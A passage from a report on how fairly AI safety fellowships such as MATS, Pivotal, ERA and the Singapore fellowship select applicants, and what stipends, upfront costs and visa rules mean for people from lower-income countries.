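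The higher figure overstates how much mentors agreed with the score, because low composite scores kept most of the applicants who had them from reaching the mentors, so no stream could rank them. The lower figure is the fairer test of that agreement. Neither figure shows how mentors would have judged the applicants they never saw.

The same limit applies to the website's defence of the relevance multipliers. Among the other values tested for adjacent and distant experience, the best combination improved the AUC by no more than 0.01, so the discount agreed well with the mentors' choices. But mentors may simply prefer applicants who have worked on their subject, so this agreement is not evidence that people with distant experience do worse research. The 480 people in this test had also already passed the earlier stages.

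The choice of weights seems to matter little. Weighting all five attributes equally produced an AUC of 0.675, compared with 0.674 for the weights MATS used. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices reached 0.710, although the margins of error overlap. The fitted weights dropped machine-learning engineering entirely and more than tripled the weight of mathematics. If that result held up in later rounds, it would help many people far from a hub, because mathematics needs neither a laboratory nor a cloud-computing budget. It may not hold up, since the attributes overlap and only 65 of the 480 people had a ranking.

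Using the composite as a strict cut-off would be more worrying for outsiders. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends excluding everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the mentors, on the grounds that streams almost never rank them. The accompanying table contradicts this, showing that streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked people in the table, or a quarter. Some of them may have arrived by the side routes, but a strict cut-off would presumably close those routes too.

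### The coding test

For several rounds MATS used a timed test from CodeSignal, a coding-assessment company. The test was the same version in rounds 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 (summer 2026 is round 10.0). *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' results with whether they got in and how highly their mentors rated them during the fellowship.

| Round | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
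|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a value near 0 means that fellows with better test results did not tend to get better ratings. The test therefore predicted admission fairly well, as expected given that MATS used it in selection, but it did not predict how mentors rated fellows' performance. The website calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

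Range restriction makes the finding weaker than it looks. Only people who got in have mentor ratings, and good test results had helped many of them get in. Their test results therefore vary less than those of all applicants, which makes a real relationship harder to detect in a group of about 70. Also, someone with a mediocre test result probably got in because of another strength, such as an excellent research record. That strength would raise the person's ratings and could hide any benefit that the better coders got from their coding. A test could be useful for sorting 900 applicants and still show no relationship with the ratings of the few who got in. The analysis reports no correction for either problem.

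The ratings are imperfect too. Mentors scored fellows on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but the scores tended to rise and fall together, so each mentor may have been recording one general impression. If a fellow writes excellent code on a project that fails, the rating may not reflect the quality of the code.

However, the same restrictions apply to everything else MATS knew about these applicants, and some of that information was more useful. For example, reviewers' assessments of research independence appeared somewhat related to the ratings in rounds 8.0 and 9.0. The coding test showed no clear benefit in any of the three rounds. The test was probably a poor guide to choosing among strong applicants, and its value for screening the whole pool is unknown.

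Evidence from the summer 2026 round seems at first to favour the test. MATS, by then using a customised version, sent 14 applicants to mentors because they scored in the top tenth on coding, although they had not advanced in the usual way. Streams ranked five of them. The website compares these 14 with the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally, none of whom was ranked.

The gap in that comparison can't all be credited to the coding test, because the two groups differed in far more than coding. According to the table in *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, the strong coders had an average composite score of 2.55, while the comparison group averaged 0.06. The coders' average was also slightly above the 2.46 for all empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, and the website does not make clear why people with such scores needed a special route. A fairer benchmark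 is all empirical-track applicants at that stage, of whom streams ranked 19%. Streams ranked five of the 14 strong coders, or 36%, but with so few people the margin of error runs from 16% to 61%.

The case for dropping the test is that it takes applicants' time and adds little. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the coding result to the composite raised the AUC among people who had reached the mentors only from 0.677 to 0.688, a difference that could easily be chance.

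The argument for keeping the coding test is that a self-taught programmer in Kampala can do well on it without a famous university, a publication or a referee known in Berkeley. If MATS removed the test and changed nothing else, research experience and references would count for relatively more, and both are easier to get near a hub. However, the test favours people with time to practise, and the technology can fail, as Boyd Kane found.

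These two arguments are compatible, because a test can rank admitted applicants poorly and still help a few outsiders reach a mentor. To find out whether it does, MATS would need to compare applicants with and without useful contacts and see how many in each group would have advanced if the test had not counted. The website does not include that comparison, so the claim that the test helps outsiders is plausible but unproven.

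MATS also has alternatives that require no contacts. In summer 2026, about 400 empirical-track applicants took a test of "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions and explanations deserve attention. Adding the first part of that test to the composite raised the AUC by 0.051, more than adding the coding result did, although this too could be chance. MATS still tested coding in the autumn round, with a new test about writing checks on a language model's output. One person won a place despite scoring 435 out of 600 on it, apparently low compared with other applicants. That person also took a research-taste test built around a fictional AI scenario.

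### References and familiarity with the field

Applicants to the summer round could name up to two referees, and the website sorts these by where they worked. The table gives the share of applicants with and without each kind of referee whom at least one stream ranked, from *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*

| Kind of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with | Ranked, without |
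|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy body | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Having a referee at an AI safety organisation was associated with by far the largest advantage. The reference itself may explain only part of that advantage. Applicants with such a referee have usually worked with someone in the field, so they probably had more relevant experience and a better idea of what mentors wanted. Both would have helped them even if nobody had read the reference.

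References from safety organisations were also much less useful for predicting how fellows performed. In round 9.0, the only one with data on both referees and mentor ratings, the 32 fellows with such a referee had an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee added no predictive value once reviewers' scores were taken into account. Range restriction affects this result as well, because all 86 people had been admitted.

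The author nevertheless recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee at a safety organisation, and using the coding test less. Adopting both would favour people who already know someone in the field, on weak evidence that they do better work. Public sources do not establish whether MATS did either, but it had already told applicants in late 2025 that references from known researchers and reputable professionals were significant signals.

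Applicants without such contacts still have a chance. Of the 189 people whom streams ranked, 140, or about three in four, had no referee at an AI safety organisation. MATS also makes the referee's task fairly easy. If the applicant gets far enough, it sends the referee a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. A busy professor in Lusaka who has never heard of MATS may be more willing to fill in a form than to write a letter.

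Knowledge of the field's priorities mattered too. Applicants had to put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored their answers by how closely they matched a reference order. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth on this score and 15.1% of those in the highest, as reported in *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*

This question screens for people who share the programme's aims, which is reasonable for a charity with a particular purpose. Its effect on outsiders is harder to judge. Someone who first thought about AI because of fraud or job losses in their own country might rank the risks differently from someone who learned the subject at a Berkeley reading group, though free online courses could teach either of them the usual arguments. By contrast, the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed predicted hardly anything, so someone who has had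 access to only one good course may be at little disadvantage.

### Applications that look machine-written

MATS now forbids applicants from using language models to write any part of an application, unless a form or test specifically allows it. It monitors for such use and may disqualify applicants for it. In the summer 2026 round, it ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text it analysed, or 37%.

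Applicants whose essays looked machine-written did somewhat worse. For the essay with the most data, streams ranked 5.1% of them, compared with 9.7% of applicants whose answer looked human. Reviewers may have penalised prose they suspected was machine-written, or the essays may have been weaker. The website's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* cannot separate the two explanations.

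The detector makes mistakes, and according to the same analysis, these may be especially common for non-native English writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own work. Using a language model for help with English is therefore a risk for them here, as it is on LessWrong. The analysis doesn't break down its results by first language, so the size of this problem is unknown. The website's author wanted a more explicit policy for fairness, and the current rule is at least clear. A careful applicant would not use a language model on the text at all and would ask a friend to read it instead.

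### How uncertain selection is

Even with everything in an application, MATS could predict mentors' ratings only loosely. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that a statistical model accounted for 8% of the variance in ratings between fellows in round 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The accompanying text gives 25% as the upper limit, which two of these figures exceed. All three may be too high, because a model with several inputs and only 55 to 67 people tends to fit some of the noise. They also cover only people who got in, and a model might do better at distinguishing these people from the weakest applicants.

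Much of a fellow's performance depends on things an application cannot show, such as whether the mentor is a good match and whether the project works. Many narrowly rejected applicants would therefore probably have done about as well as many who were narrowly accepted. This makes them a useful comparison group for measuring what a fellowship achieves, and it means a rejection is weak evidence about someone's ability.

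Applying again may be worthwhile. In summer 2026, MATS streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Even among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, returning applicants were ranked more often (25.9% compared with 14.6%). Some of the difference presumably comes from who chooses to return, since people who did badly the first time may not bother. Those who do return may also have gained experience or learned how the process works.

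### Which groups get through

*Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares outcomes by gender and race. In summer 2026, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women received an offer or a place on the waiting list, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Women had the higher rate in two of the three earlier rounds. Many applicants did not give their gender, and most racial groups were too small for firm conclusions.

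The website's text and table also disagree about education. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that the pool is moving slowly towards people with fewer formal qualifications, but the table shows the reverse from round 6.0 to 9.0. The share with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification fell from 44% to 35%, and the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%. The table shows only 8% with doctorates for summer 2026, but this apparent drop is probably a fault in the data, because that column adds up to 75% while the others add up to about 100%.

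None of these analyses breaks the results down by applicants' country, income or distance from a hub. The share of fellows who are international can't be used to work out selection rates, because MATS does not say how many people applied from each place. If few Kenyans get in, for example, it could be because few apply, because the screen removes most of them, or because mentors choose other people. Publicity might help with the first problem, a different treatment of "distant" experience with the second, and better evidence of ability with the third. MATS presumably knows where its applicants live, so it could measure access better than any of the 31 analyses does, by calculating a selection rate for each region at each stage and checking whether people from lower-income countries get the 0.60 multiplier more often.

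### The hours an application takes

MATS estimates that the first form takes one to two hours, which is little time for a chance at a fully funded fellowship. Most unsuccessful applicants to the summer 2026 round never had to write applications to individual streams, but applicants who advance spend much more time applying.

The person who won a place in the autumn round despite a low coding score spent 35 to 40 hours applying. The first form took about two hours and the tests took four. Writing 14 answers for nine streams, about 4,500 words, took 20 to 25 hours, and preparing for a 25-minute interview took another ten. Eight of the nine streams rejected the application. In hindsight, the applicant thought that three to five streams and about 24 hours would have been enough. MATS had advised that applying to more streams brings little benefit.

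One applicant to the summer 2024 round recorded spending 31 hours on the application. This person had more interviews than most, including nine in one week. Some streams ask for much more work than others. In late 2025, MATS said one stream's work test took about 12 hours of research.

The deadlines can matter as much as the total time required. The autumn applicant had about a week to complete the tests and write all the stream answers, the kind of short timetable that Kane criticised. Someone with a 40-hour job would have to use every evening and most of the weekend, and a parent might not manage it. People in lower-income countries may also find it harder to take unpaid leave.

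The autumn applicant's case also shows that newcomers to the field can get an interview. This person had no machine-learning experience on their CV, but did have three research papers on mathematics and automated planning, one with a well-known co-author. They suspected that an essay describing a detailed experiment had won them the interview. Writing such an essay requires knowledge and time but no laboratory.

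### What rejected applicants learn

About 6% of applicants are selected, and the contents of the rejection letter affect whether the others improve and reapply. In 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Nearly all encouraged people to reapply. Almost half recommended BlueDot Impact, which is useful to newcomers but frustrating for people who have already taken all its courses. A few letters were only a few sentences long and gave almost no advice.

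MATS was among the better examples. It sent different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage received long comments on their work test and resources for their project. A language model appears to have written much of the feedback. ML4Good had seven versions of its letter, including ones for people who were overqualified, too early in their careers or better suited to its other track. Kane's complaint about praise without a usable explanation may therefore be fair to many programmes, but not all.

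One reason to keep letters vague is to save staff time. Another is that individual comments may create legal risks in some countries, as a person with experience of large recruitment rounds pointed out in reply to the forum post. One compromise is to describe the common features of strong answers and of weak ones, and let applicants judge their own.

The summer 2026 scoring system could have made it easy to write more specific rejection letters. It was designed to give each empirical-track applicant who passed the first screen separate marks for research, engineering, mathematics and soft skills, along with the relevance rating. Applicants who learned that their research was strong but "distant" would have reason to take on a safety project. Without that information, they might spend the next six months practising coding problems.

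The forum writer sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track and people who are unlikely to be a good fit. The writer also notes that these categories leave out people who could not take part because of visas, location or money. These people need to know which programmes can pay their costs, help with a visa or let them work from home, since more training would not solve their problem.

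## What taking part costs and who pays

A well-funded fellowship usually provides a flight, housing or rent money, weekday meals and a stipend. Many fellowships also pay for compute, the computing power needed for experiments on AI models. Fellows give up a salary, may still have to pay rent or support relatives at home, and sometimes have to buy a ticket or pay a deposit before they receive any money. Most have also spent weeks or months preparing without pay, as have the many applicants who never get an offer.

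### What the programmes pay

The table below gives recent terms for eight programmes. The report has not yet mentioned four of them. LASR Labs puts participants into teams in London to write a research paper. Two more are in Cambridge, England. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a general AI safety fellowship, and LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (EU Law)* describes one for lawyers. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) announced its first fellowship in *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*.

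| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Per week | Housing | Travel and food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $1,600 | Free | Travel, weekday lunch and dinner |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | £667 or £889 | £2,000 for people from outside London | Travel, weekday meals |
| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £1,154 | None listed | Flights, food |
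| GovAI, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | £12,000 | £1,000 | None listed | Help with travel, weekday lunch |
| ERA, Winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | £1,000 | Fellows rent their own | Travel, meals in working hours |
| LawAI, Winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | £1,000 | £7,000 for relocation and housing | For fellows living outside Cambridge, refunds for commuting within the UK and for travel and meals during one in-person week |
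| Singapore, autumn 2026 | 11 weeks | S$5,000 a month | About S$1,150 | Free | Travel |
| Sydney, early 2026 | 7 weeks in person, up to two days a week | None | None | None | Lunch; flights for a few |

Most of these stipends are very high by the standards of a lower-income country. MATS pays $4,800 for three weeks, which is more than the average person earns in a year in any country the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The stipends have been rising. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* offered £11,000, and Pivotal's *Applications Open* offered £5,000 for summer 2025. *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), on the listings site Opportunities for Youth, gave a stipend of $12,500 for the autumn 2026 round of MATS. The round after that pays about 50% more.

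A programme's compute budget can be larger than its stipend. MATS's compute budget was $20,000 in the same listing, and SASH offers up to US$30,000 per project, roughly three times what a fellow there receives in cash. Fellows cannot spend this money on rent, but it removes the shortage of computing power that holds back many students in Africa.

Anthropic's fellowship pays far more than any in the table. Fellows receive $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for compute, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. But the job listing *AI Safety Fellow* requires applicants to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which rules out most people in lower-income countries.

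The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship is built for people who live nearby. Only Saturdays are compulsory, so local participants can keep their jobs and lose little income. Someone from Nairobi would have to pay seven weeks' rent in Sydney as well as the flight. The organisers may refund top candidates' flights, but only up to the price of a flight within Australia and New Zealand. They also hold applicants from abroad to a much higher standard.

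### Housing in Cambridge

A larger stipend does not always leave a fellow better off. ERA used to give fellows free accommodation and a salary at a rate of £34,125 a year, according to Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, which was aimed at students in Egypt. Opportunities for Youth (2026) listed the same terms for the ten-week summer round, which works out to a salary of about £6,560. ERA now pays £10,000 for ten weeks, but it no longer provides accommodation, and part of the stipend is for housing, according to its FAQ page.

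The increase in ERA's stipend is about £3,440, or £344 a week, so the change leaves fellows worse off if their room costs more than that. Judging by LawAI's terms, the increase could be too small. LawAI pays the same £1,000 a week for ten weeks in the same city, and adds £7,000 for people who relocate, about twice ERA's increase. The £7,000 also has to cover moving costs, so it is not a direct estimate of rent.

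The change also means fellows may need money sooner. At £344 a week, a month's rent is about £1,500, and many landlords want that in advance, plus a deposit. Under the old terms, a fellow could arrive with very little money. ERA helps fellows find places to share, which should reduce the rent and the risk of being cheated by a landlord they have never met.

### Costs that stay with the fellow

For professionals in rich countries, the largest cost is often lost salary. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, an essay from Pivotal, gives the hypothetical example of an early-career professional who gives up £16,000 in salary during the fellowship and receives £7,500 from Pivotal, a loss of £8,500. A programmer in Nairobi with a local employer would probably gain money over the same weeks, even at the lower of Pivotal's two rates.

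Participants can rarely keep part of their salary. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities take part for 20 hours a week, with a proportionally smaller stipend. People who need a J-1 visa, the American exchange-visitor visa that MATS arranges, cannot take part part-time in Berkeley.

Fellows have to keep paying rent at home unless they can sublet or give up the flat. Those who support parents or siblings have to keep sending money, and those with young children may have to pay for childcare if a partner or grandparent cannot provide it. None of the programmes in the table lists an allowance for dependants. The stipend can cover these costs, but bills can come due before it arrives.

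Fellows may have to pay tax on their stipend and on the value of free housing. MATS treats its stipend as a private grant and warns fellows that they may owe tax on it where they are tax residents. An information sheet from the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2024) gives the example of a visiting fellow who receives S$2,000 a month and a free room worth another S$1,477. If the fellow is a tax resident, the full S$3,477 a month is taxable. That example covers a nine-month stay, and the rules may differ for an eleven-week one, so a fellow would need to check before spending the money.

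Some programmes reimburse travel only after the fellow has paid for it. LawAI, for instance, holds one week of its fellowship in person for everybody, and refunds travel, lodging and meals for people based elsewhere when they submit receipts. A similar problem arises in a fellowship outside AI safety at NTU, a university in Singapore. The stipend is meant to cover the visa, the flight and living expenses, but NTU pays the first S$2,000 only after the fellow arrives, so the fellow has to find the money for the flight elsewhere first.

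### A budget for a fellow from Nairobi

A hypothetical software developer in Nairobi wins a place on the Singapore fellowship and resigns from her job to take it. She earns S$1,000 a month (about US$770 at S$1.30 to the US dollar), roughly twice the average income in a country at the top of the lower-middle-income class, which includes Kenya. She spends S$900 a month and saves the rest. While she is away, she still pays S$400 a month towards rent and her parents' expenses.

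The figures for moving costs come from the *Singapore International Graduate Award (SINGA)*, a doctoral scholarship from A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. A*STAR gives foreign students up to S$1,500 for airfare and S$1,000 for settling in, and it estimates that meals off campus start at S$450 a month. These are allowances and estimates for students, so a ticket from Nairobi could cost more or less than the airfare allowance.

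Suppose she buys the ticket herself and claims the money back, and the first stipend payment comes at the end of the first month. SASH may well pay sooner or book the flight for her. The fellowship runs from 21 September to 4 December, so the budget includes two and a half months of stipend.

| In Singapore dollars | Before the first payment | Whole fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Airfare | 1,500 | 0, after the refund |
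| Settling in | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Food in Singapore | 450 | 1,125 |
| Rent and family at home | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total spending | 3,350 | 3,125 |
| Stipend | 0 | 12,500 |
| Balance | −3,350 | +9,375 |

If the fellowship leads to no job, she goes home with S$9,375, before tax and any visa costs. At S$900 a month, that would support her for about ten months while she looked for work, so she gains financially even if her research career ends there. By contrast, the professional in the Pivotal essay can easily pay for a flight but loses £8,500 by going.

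But to collect that money, she first needs S$3,350, which is more than three months' salary. Saving S$100 a month, she would need nearly three years. An applicant with a credit card or well-off parents could easily borrow that amount for a month, but she may have to turn down a place that would leave her better off. A higher stipend wouldn't help, because it would arrive after the bills are due.

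SASH could solve most of this problem by changing when and how it pays. If it booked the flight, she would need S$1,850. If it also paid the first month's stipend a week before she left, she would need almost nothing. The programme's total spending would stay the same unless someone took the advance and didn't turn up. A programme could limit that risk by paying only part of the stipend early.

### Unpaid time before the offer

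The budget leaves out everything the developer did to win the place. Applicants put in this effort whether or not they succeed, and programmes compensate them for little of it.

The applications alone can take a lot of time. The blogger yeedrag recorded spending about 60 hours on seven of them in 2025, including 22 on MATS, 17.5 on the Astra fellowship in Berkeley and 3.5 on ERA. yeedrag received three offers, a far higher success rate than most applicants have. Astra accepted the coding score and references from the MATS application, so some of the work counted for both.

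Pivotal's essay on applying treats an application as a bet. Its inputs amount to this formula:

expected value = p × (stipend − income given up + other benefits) − value of the time spent applying + £10

Here p is the applicant's chance of getting in. "Other benefits" means the value they place on what the fellowship offers besides money, such as contacts and a chance to reduce the risks of AI. The £10 represents what they learn by applying. In one of the essay's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting in, would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings for a £7,500 stipend, and values the other benefits at £8,000. The application takes four hours, which the student values at £20 an hour. The formula gives 0.02 × £12,500 − £80 + £10, or £180, so the student should apply.

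For the early-career professional, who has a 10% chance and values the other benefits at £10,000, the same formula gives −£20 if the application takes three hours at £60 an hour, and +£40 if it takes two. One extra hour can therefore make applying not worthwhile for a busy person. Pivotal later shortened its form for this reason, and expected most people applying for summer 2026 to finish the main part in under an hour and each mentor's section in 15 to 30 minutes. GovAI pays candidates for the work test in its second round, which helps people who would otherwise lose a day's wages.

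The essay includes the caveat that its calculator values every pound equally, although a lower income may mean that one person saves a little less and another can't pay the rent. For the Nairobi developer, the formula would favour applying without accounting for whether she can find S$3,350 in September. It also leaves out the time people spend becoming good enough to apply, which is usually much longer than the time they spend on the application.

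Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, describes her attempt to move into the field in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). She spent six months volunteering for two AI safety organisations, taking courses and attending events, and treated her paid work "like a side project". By June she had promising leads but no confirmed contract. In reply, Karen Maria Alston, who had followed a similar path, asked whether the field was unintentionally selecting people who can afford long periods of uncertainty. Marais thought such selection might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a small number of donors.

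Both women wanted jobs in areas such as design and communications, where fellowships are less common, so their experience may not be typical of researchers. But unpaid work is also a normal step towards a research fellowship. SPAR, MARS and AI Safety Camp do not pay participants, according to yeedrag. People can usually fit these programmes around a job, so someone with free evenings can afford to take part. They are harder to join for someone who works two jobs or cares for children after work.

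Leaving work to prepare full-time is much riskier. If the developer in Nairobi did so for six months, she would spend S$5,400 in savings, assuming she had that much. At a selection rate of 5%, applying to one fellowship like Singapore's would bring her about S$470 on average (5% of S$9,375). Applying to several and preparing well for six months would both improve her chances, but most people in her position would still use up their savings without getting a place.

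Such a gamble can still be reasonable for someone who cares a great deal about the work. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who takes six months off to look for a job in the field. The search is worthwhile if her expected gain per month exceeds the monthly cost of being out of work. That gain depends on how often suitable jobs appear, her chance of getting each one and how much she values the job. With the essay's numbers she breaks even, although she will probably not find a job. According to the essay, the problem is worst for mid-career people, who have the most to lose, and probably less severe for people just starting out.

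A new graduate has little salary to forgo. But the engineer in the model starts with six months' savings. Someone without those savings can't take the risk, even if it would be worthwhile, and a graduate in a lower-income country is much less likely to have them.

### Would fellows come without a stipend?

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 30% of the 72 respondents (about 22 people) said they would have taken part without a stipend. A funder might conclude that MATS could save money by paying stipends only to those who need them.

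The survey of MATS alumni does not show that stipends are unnecessary. Most of the alumni did not say that they would have come unpaid. The survey also covered only people who had applied, got in and taken up their places, so it missed anyone who couldn't afford the months of preparation, or who needed more money than MATS offered or needed it sooner. Participants in the Sydney fellowship, which paid no stipend, would presumably all say they were willing to come without one, but their answers would not show how many people stayed away for lack of a stipend.

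Alumni also give up nothing by saying yes in a survey. They answer knowing what the fellowship did for them, whereas applicants have to decide before they know. And someone who could manage without the stipend might still need the flight and the free room, which MATS provides separately.

At least 18 of the 126 people offered a place at MATS for summer 2026 did not take it up. MATS could ask them why, which would show whether money still stops people after they receive an offer. To find people whom money stopped earlier, MATS would have to ask those who abandoned an application, or students on introductory courses who never started one.

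## Visas and the right to take part

Some people may turn down a fellowship they can afford because they cannot get a visa. Immigration rules usually classify people who come for a few months as workers, students or visitors, and fellows fit none of these categories well. They do full-time research for a stipend, but they seldom have an employment contract, and most organisations that run fellowships cannot enrol them as students.

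Anthropic offered a machine-learning researcher a fellowship in the UK but could not sponsor the visa, because the fellowship did not meet the criteria for employment. The researcher, whom the grants website Manifund identifies only as L, had published at two major conferences. L needed $4,000 for the visa: $440 to apply, $95 for an appointment, $1,315 for processing and $2,150 for the health surcharge, which people on longer UK visas pay towards the country's health service.

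At the rates Anthropic pays now, L could have earned that back within two weeks, but as with the Nairobi developer's airfare, the bill comes before the stipend. L also needed a visa that did not require a sponsor, and such visas usually depend on an exceptional record or on nationality. The UK's Youth Mobility Scheme, for example, lets young Australians live and work in the country but is closed to Kenyans and Nigerians. Anthropic still does not sponsor fellows, and even those who work remotely have to stay in the United States, the UK or Canada throughout.

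### The J-1 visa, step by step

MATS uses the J-1 exchange-visitor visa for its Berkeley programme. It describes itself as a "scientific and educational seminar and independent research program", which suits a visa for educational exchange, so fellows can take part without a job or a university place.

They do need a sponsor that the US State Department has designated. A host without that designation can work through an organisation that has it. Mox, a workspace and start-up incubator in San Francisco, does this in a pilot programme for experts in AI safety and other fields, and can sometimes process people in one or two weeks. Its visitors have to support themselves, though, and pay $780 a month for membership plus the sponsor's fees. Six months of membership would cost $4,680.

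The sponsor issues a DS-2019, the form that certifies that the visitor is eligible. According to the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), the sponsor must first see proof that the visitor has enough money. The money can come from an outside organisation, so a fellowship's stipend should count. UCSC issues the form within about seven business days of receiving a complete request. Berkeley Lab, a government research laboratory, allows a month for its part of the process.

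The fellow then takes the form to a US consulate and applies for the visa, usually with an interview. Canadians can skip the consulate because border officers interview them on arrival, according to *Information on Exchange Visitor J-1 Visa* (2023) from SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. Visitors to Berkeley Lab pay $180 for SEVIS, the government's database of students and exchange visitors, and generally $190 for the visa, though both fees may have changed since the laboratory wrote its guide. At these rates, they would cost the developer in Nairobi almost half a month's salary, unless the programme refunded them.

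The laboratory warns that getting the visa can take from a week to several months. MATS makes its last Winter 2027 offers about nine weeks before the programme starts. If the sponsor's paperwork took a month, the fellow would have about five weeks for the interview and the visa, with Christmas and New Year in between. Someone who resigns as soon as an offer comes, as Boyd Kane did, could lose both the job and the fellowship if they don't get the visa. MATS sometimes lets fellows arrive late because of earlier commitments, and might also do so if a visa is delayed.

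How long a fellow can stay depends on the type of J-1. Berkeley Lab sponsors short-term scholars for up to six months, with no extension, and research scholars for up to five years. Either type is long enough for MATS's 12-week programme. But a short-term scholar who received a six-month extension from MATS would reach the visa limit before the extension ended and have to finish it outside Berkeley.

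MATS does not allow part-time participation in Berkeley on a J-1 visa, so a parent in Nairobi who could manage only 20 hours a week would have to do those hours at home or gain entry to Britain and do them there.

The home-residence rule requires some J-1 visitors to spend two years in their home country after the fellowship before they can get an H-1B work visa or permanent residence in the United States. It applies to people whose own government or the US government paid for the exchange, people who came for graduate medical training, and people whose field is on a State Department list of skills that their country needs. MATS treats its stipend as a private grant, so a MATS fellow is most likely to come under the rule through the skills list. The list varies by country, and some people can get a waiver of the rule.

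### Routes into the UK

Fellows can enter the UK either as visitors or on a work visa that the programme sponsors. Pivotal Research has used the visitor route. According to its *Entry & Visa Information* (2024), fellows could come for up to six months as Standard Visitors, under a provision for academics. Some nationalities, such as Kenyans and Nigerians, must apply for a visa before such a visit, while others, such as Australians, normally don't need one. Pivotal offered help but made fellows responsible for their own documents.

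Visitors may have to show that they are coming for a permitted activity, can support themselves and will leave at the end. Pivotal's invitation letter helps with the activity and the funding, because it describes the fellowship and the stipend. Pivotal expected a return ticket to be enough evidence of leaving in most cases. However, its guide lists flight and hotel bookings among the documents that are less useful in a visit application, so people who need a visa may want stronger evidence. The guide suggests proof of continuing studies, proof of family responsibilities or a letter from an employer granting leave. A student can easily prove continuing studies, but the Nairobi developer could not provide an employer's letter because she had resigned to take up her fellowship.

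Some of Pivotal's fellows have had no degree, and the academic provision may also suit them less well, because an immigration officer could reasonably ask whether they are academics. The guide dates from May 2024 and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, so fellows need to check the government's current rules.

Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the Fully Funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026* states that GovAI would sponsor three-month temporary work visas for its London fellows. GovAI could already sponsor visas when the fellowship was in Oxford, according to Opportunity Desk (2024). A UK fellowship can therefore sponsor visas, even though Anthropic could not sponsor one for L. Sponsorship means more administration for the programme, but fellows do not have to convince an official that full-time research with a stipend counts as a visit.

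MATS names London as the likely alternative for people who have trouble getting a US visa, but it offers no visa support for London. That alternative works well for an Australian whose J-1 is late, but a Nigerian in the same position would have to get a British visa without help from MATS, possibly in only a few weeks.

Britain has also tightened some of its visa rules. Vanguard's *Full List* (2026) reports that since 26 March 2026 the Home Office has refused sponsored student visas to people from Cameroon and Sudan who apply from abroad. The government cited a rise of more than 470% since 2021 in asylum claims by students from four countries, including these two. The measure does not cover visitors, so it should not directly stop a Cameroonian from joining a fellowship as a visitor. But it does prevent these applicants from entering the field more slowly, by taking a master's degree in Britain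 and meeting researchers there.

### Programmes that rely on another visa

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs fellowships near Harvard in Massachusetts, does not sponsor visas, and it required a work permit for its spring 2026 round. *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists summer terms of $10,000 for nine weeks and free housing for people from outside Cambridge. Foreign students already in the United States could join through OPT or CPT, two schemes that let them do work related to their degrees, but equally able applicants abroad who had no US work permit could not take part.

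Applicants have not always learned of this requirement early enough. In 2025, a commenter on the announcement of the *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety* pointed out that it appeared only at the end of the application form, so an applicant abroad could have filled in most of the form before finding out. CBAI put the requirement near the top of its announcement for spring 2026, so ineligible applicants can see it before they start the form.

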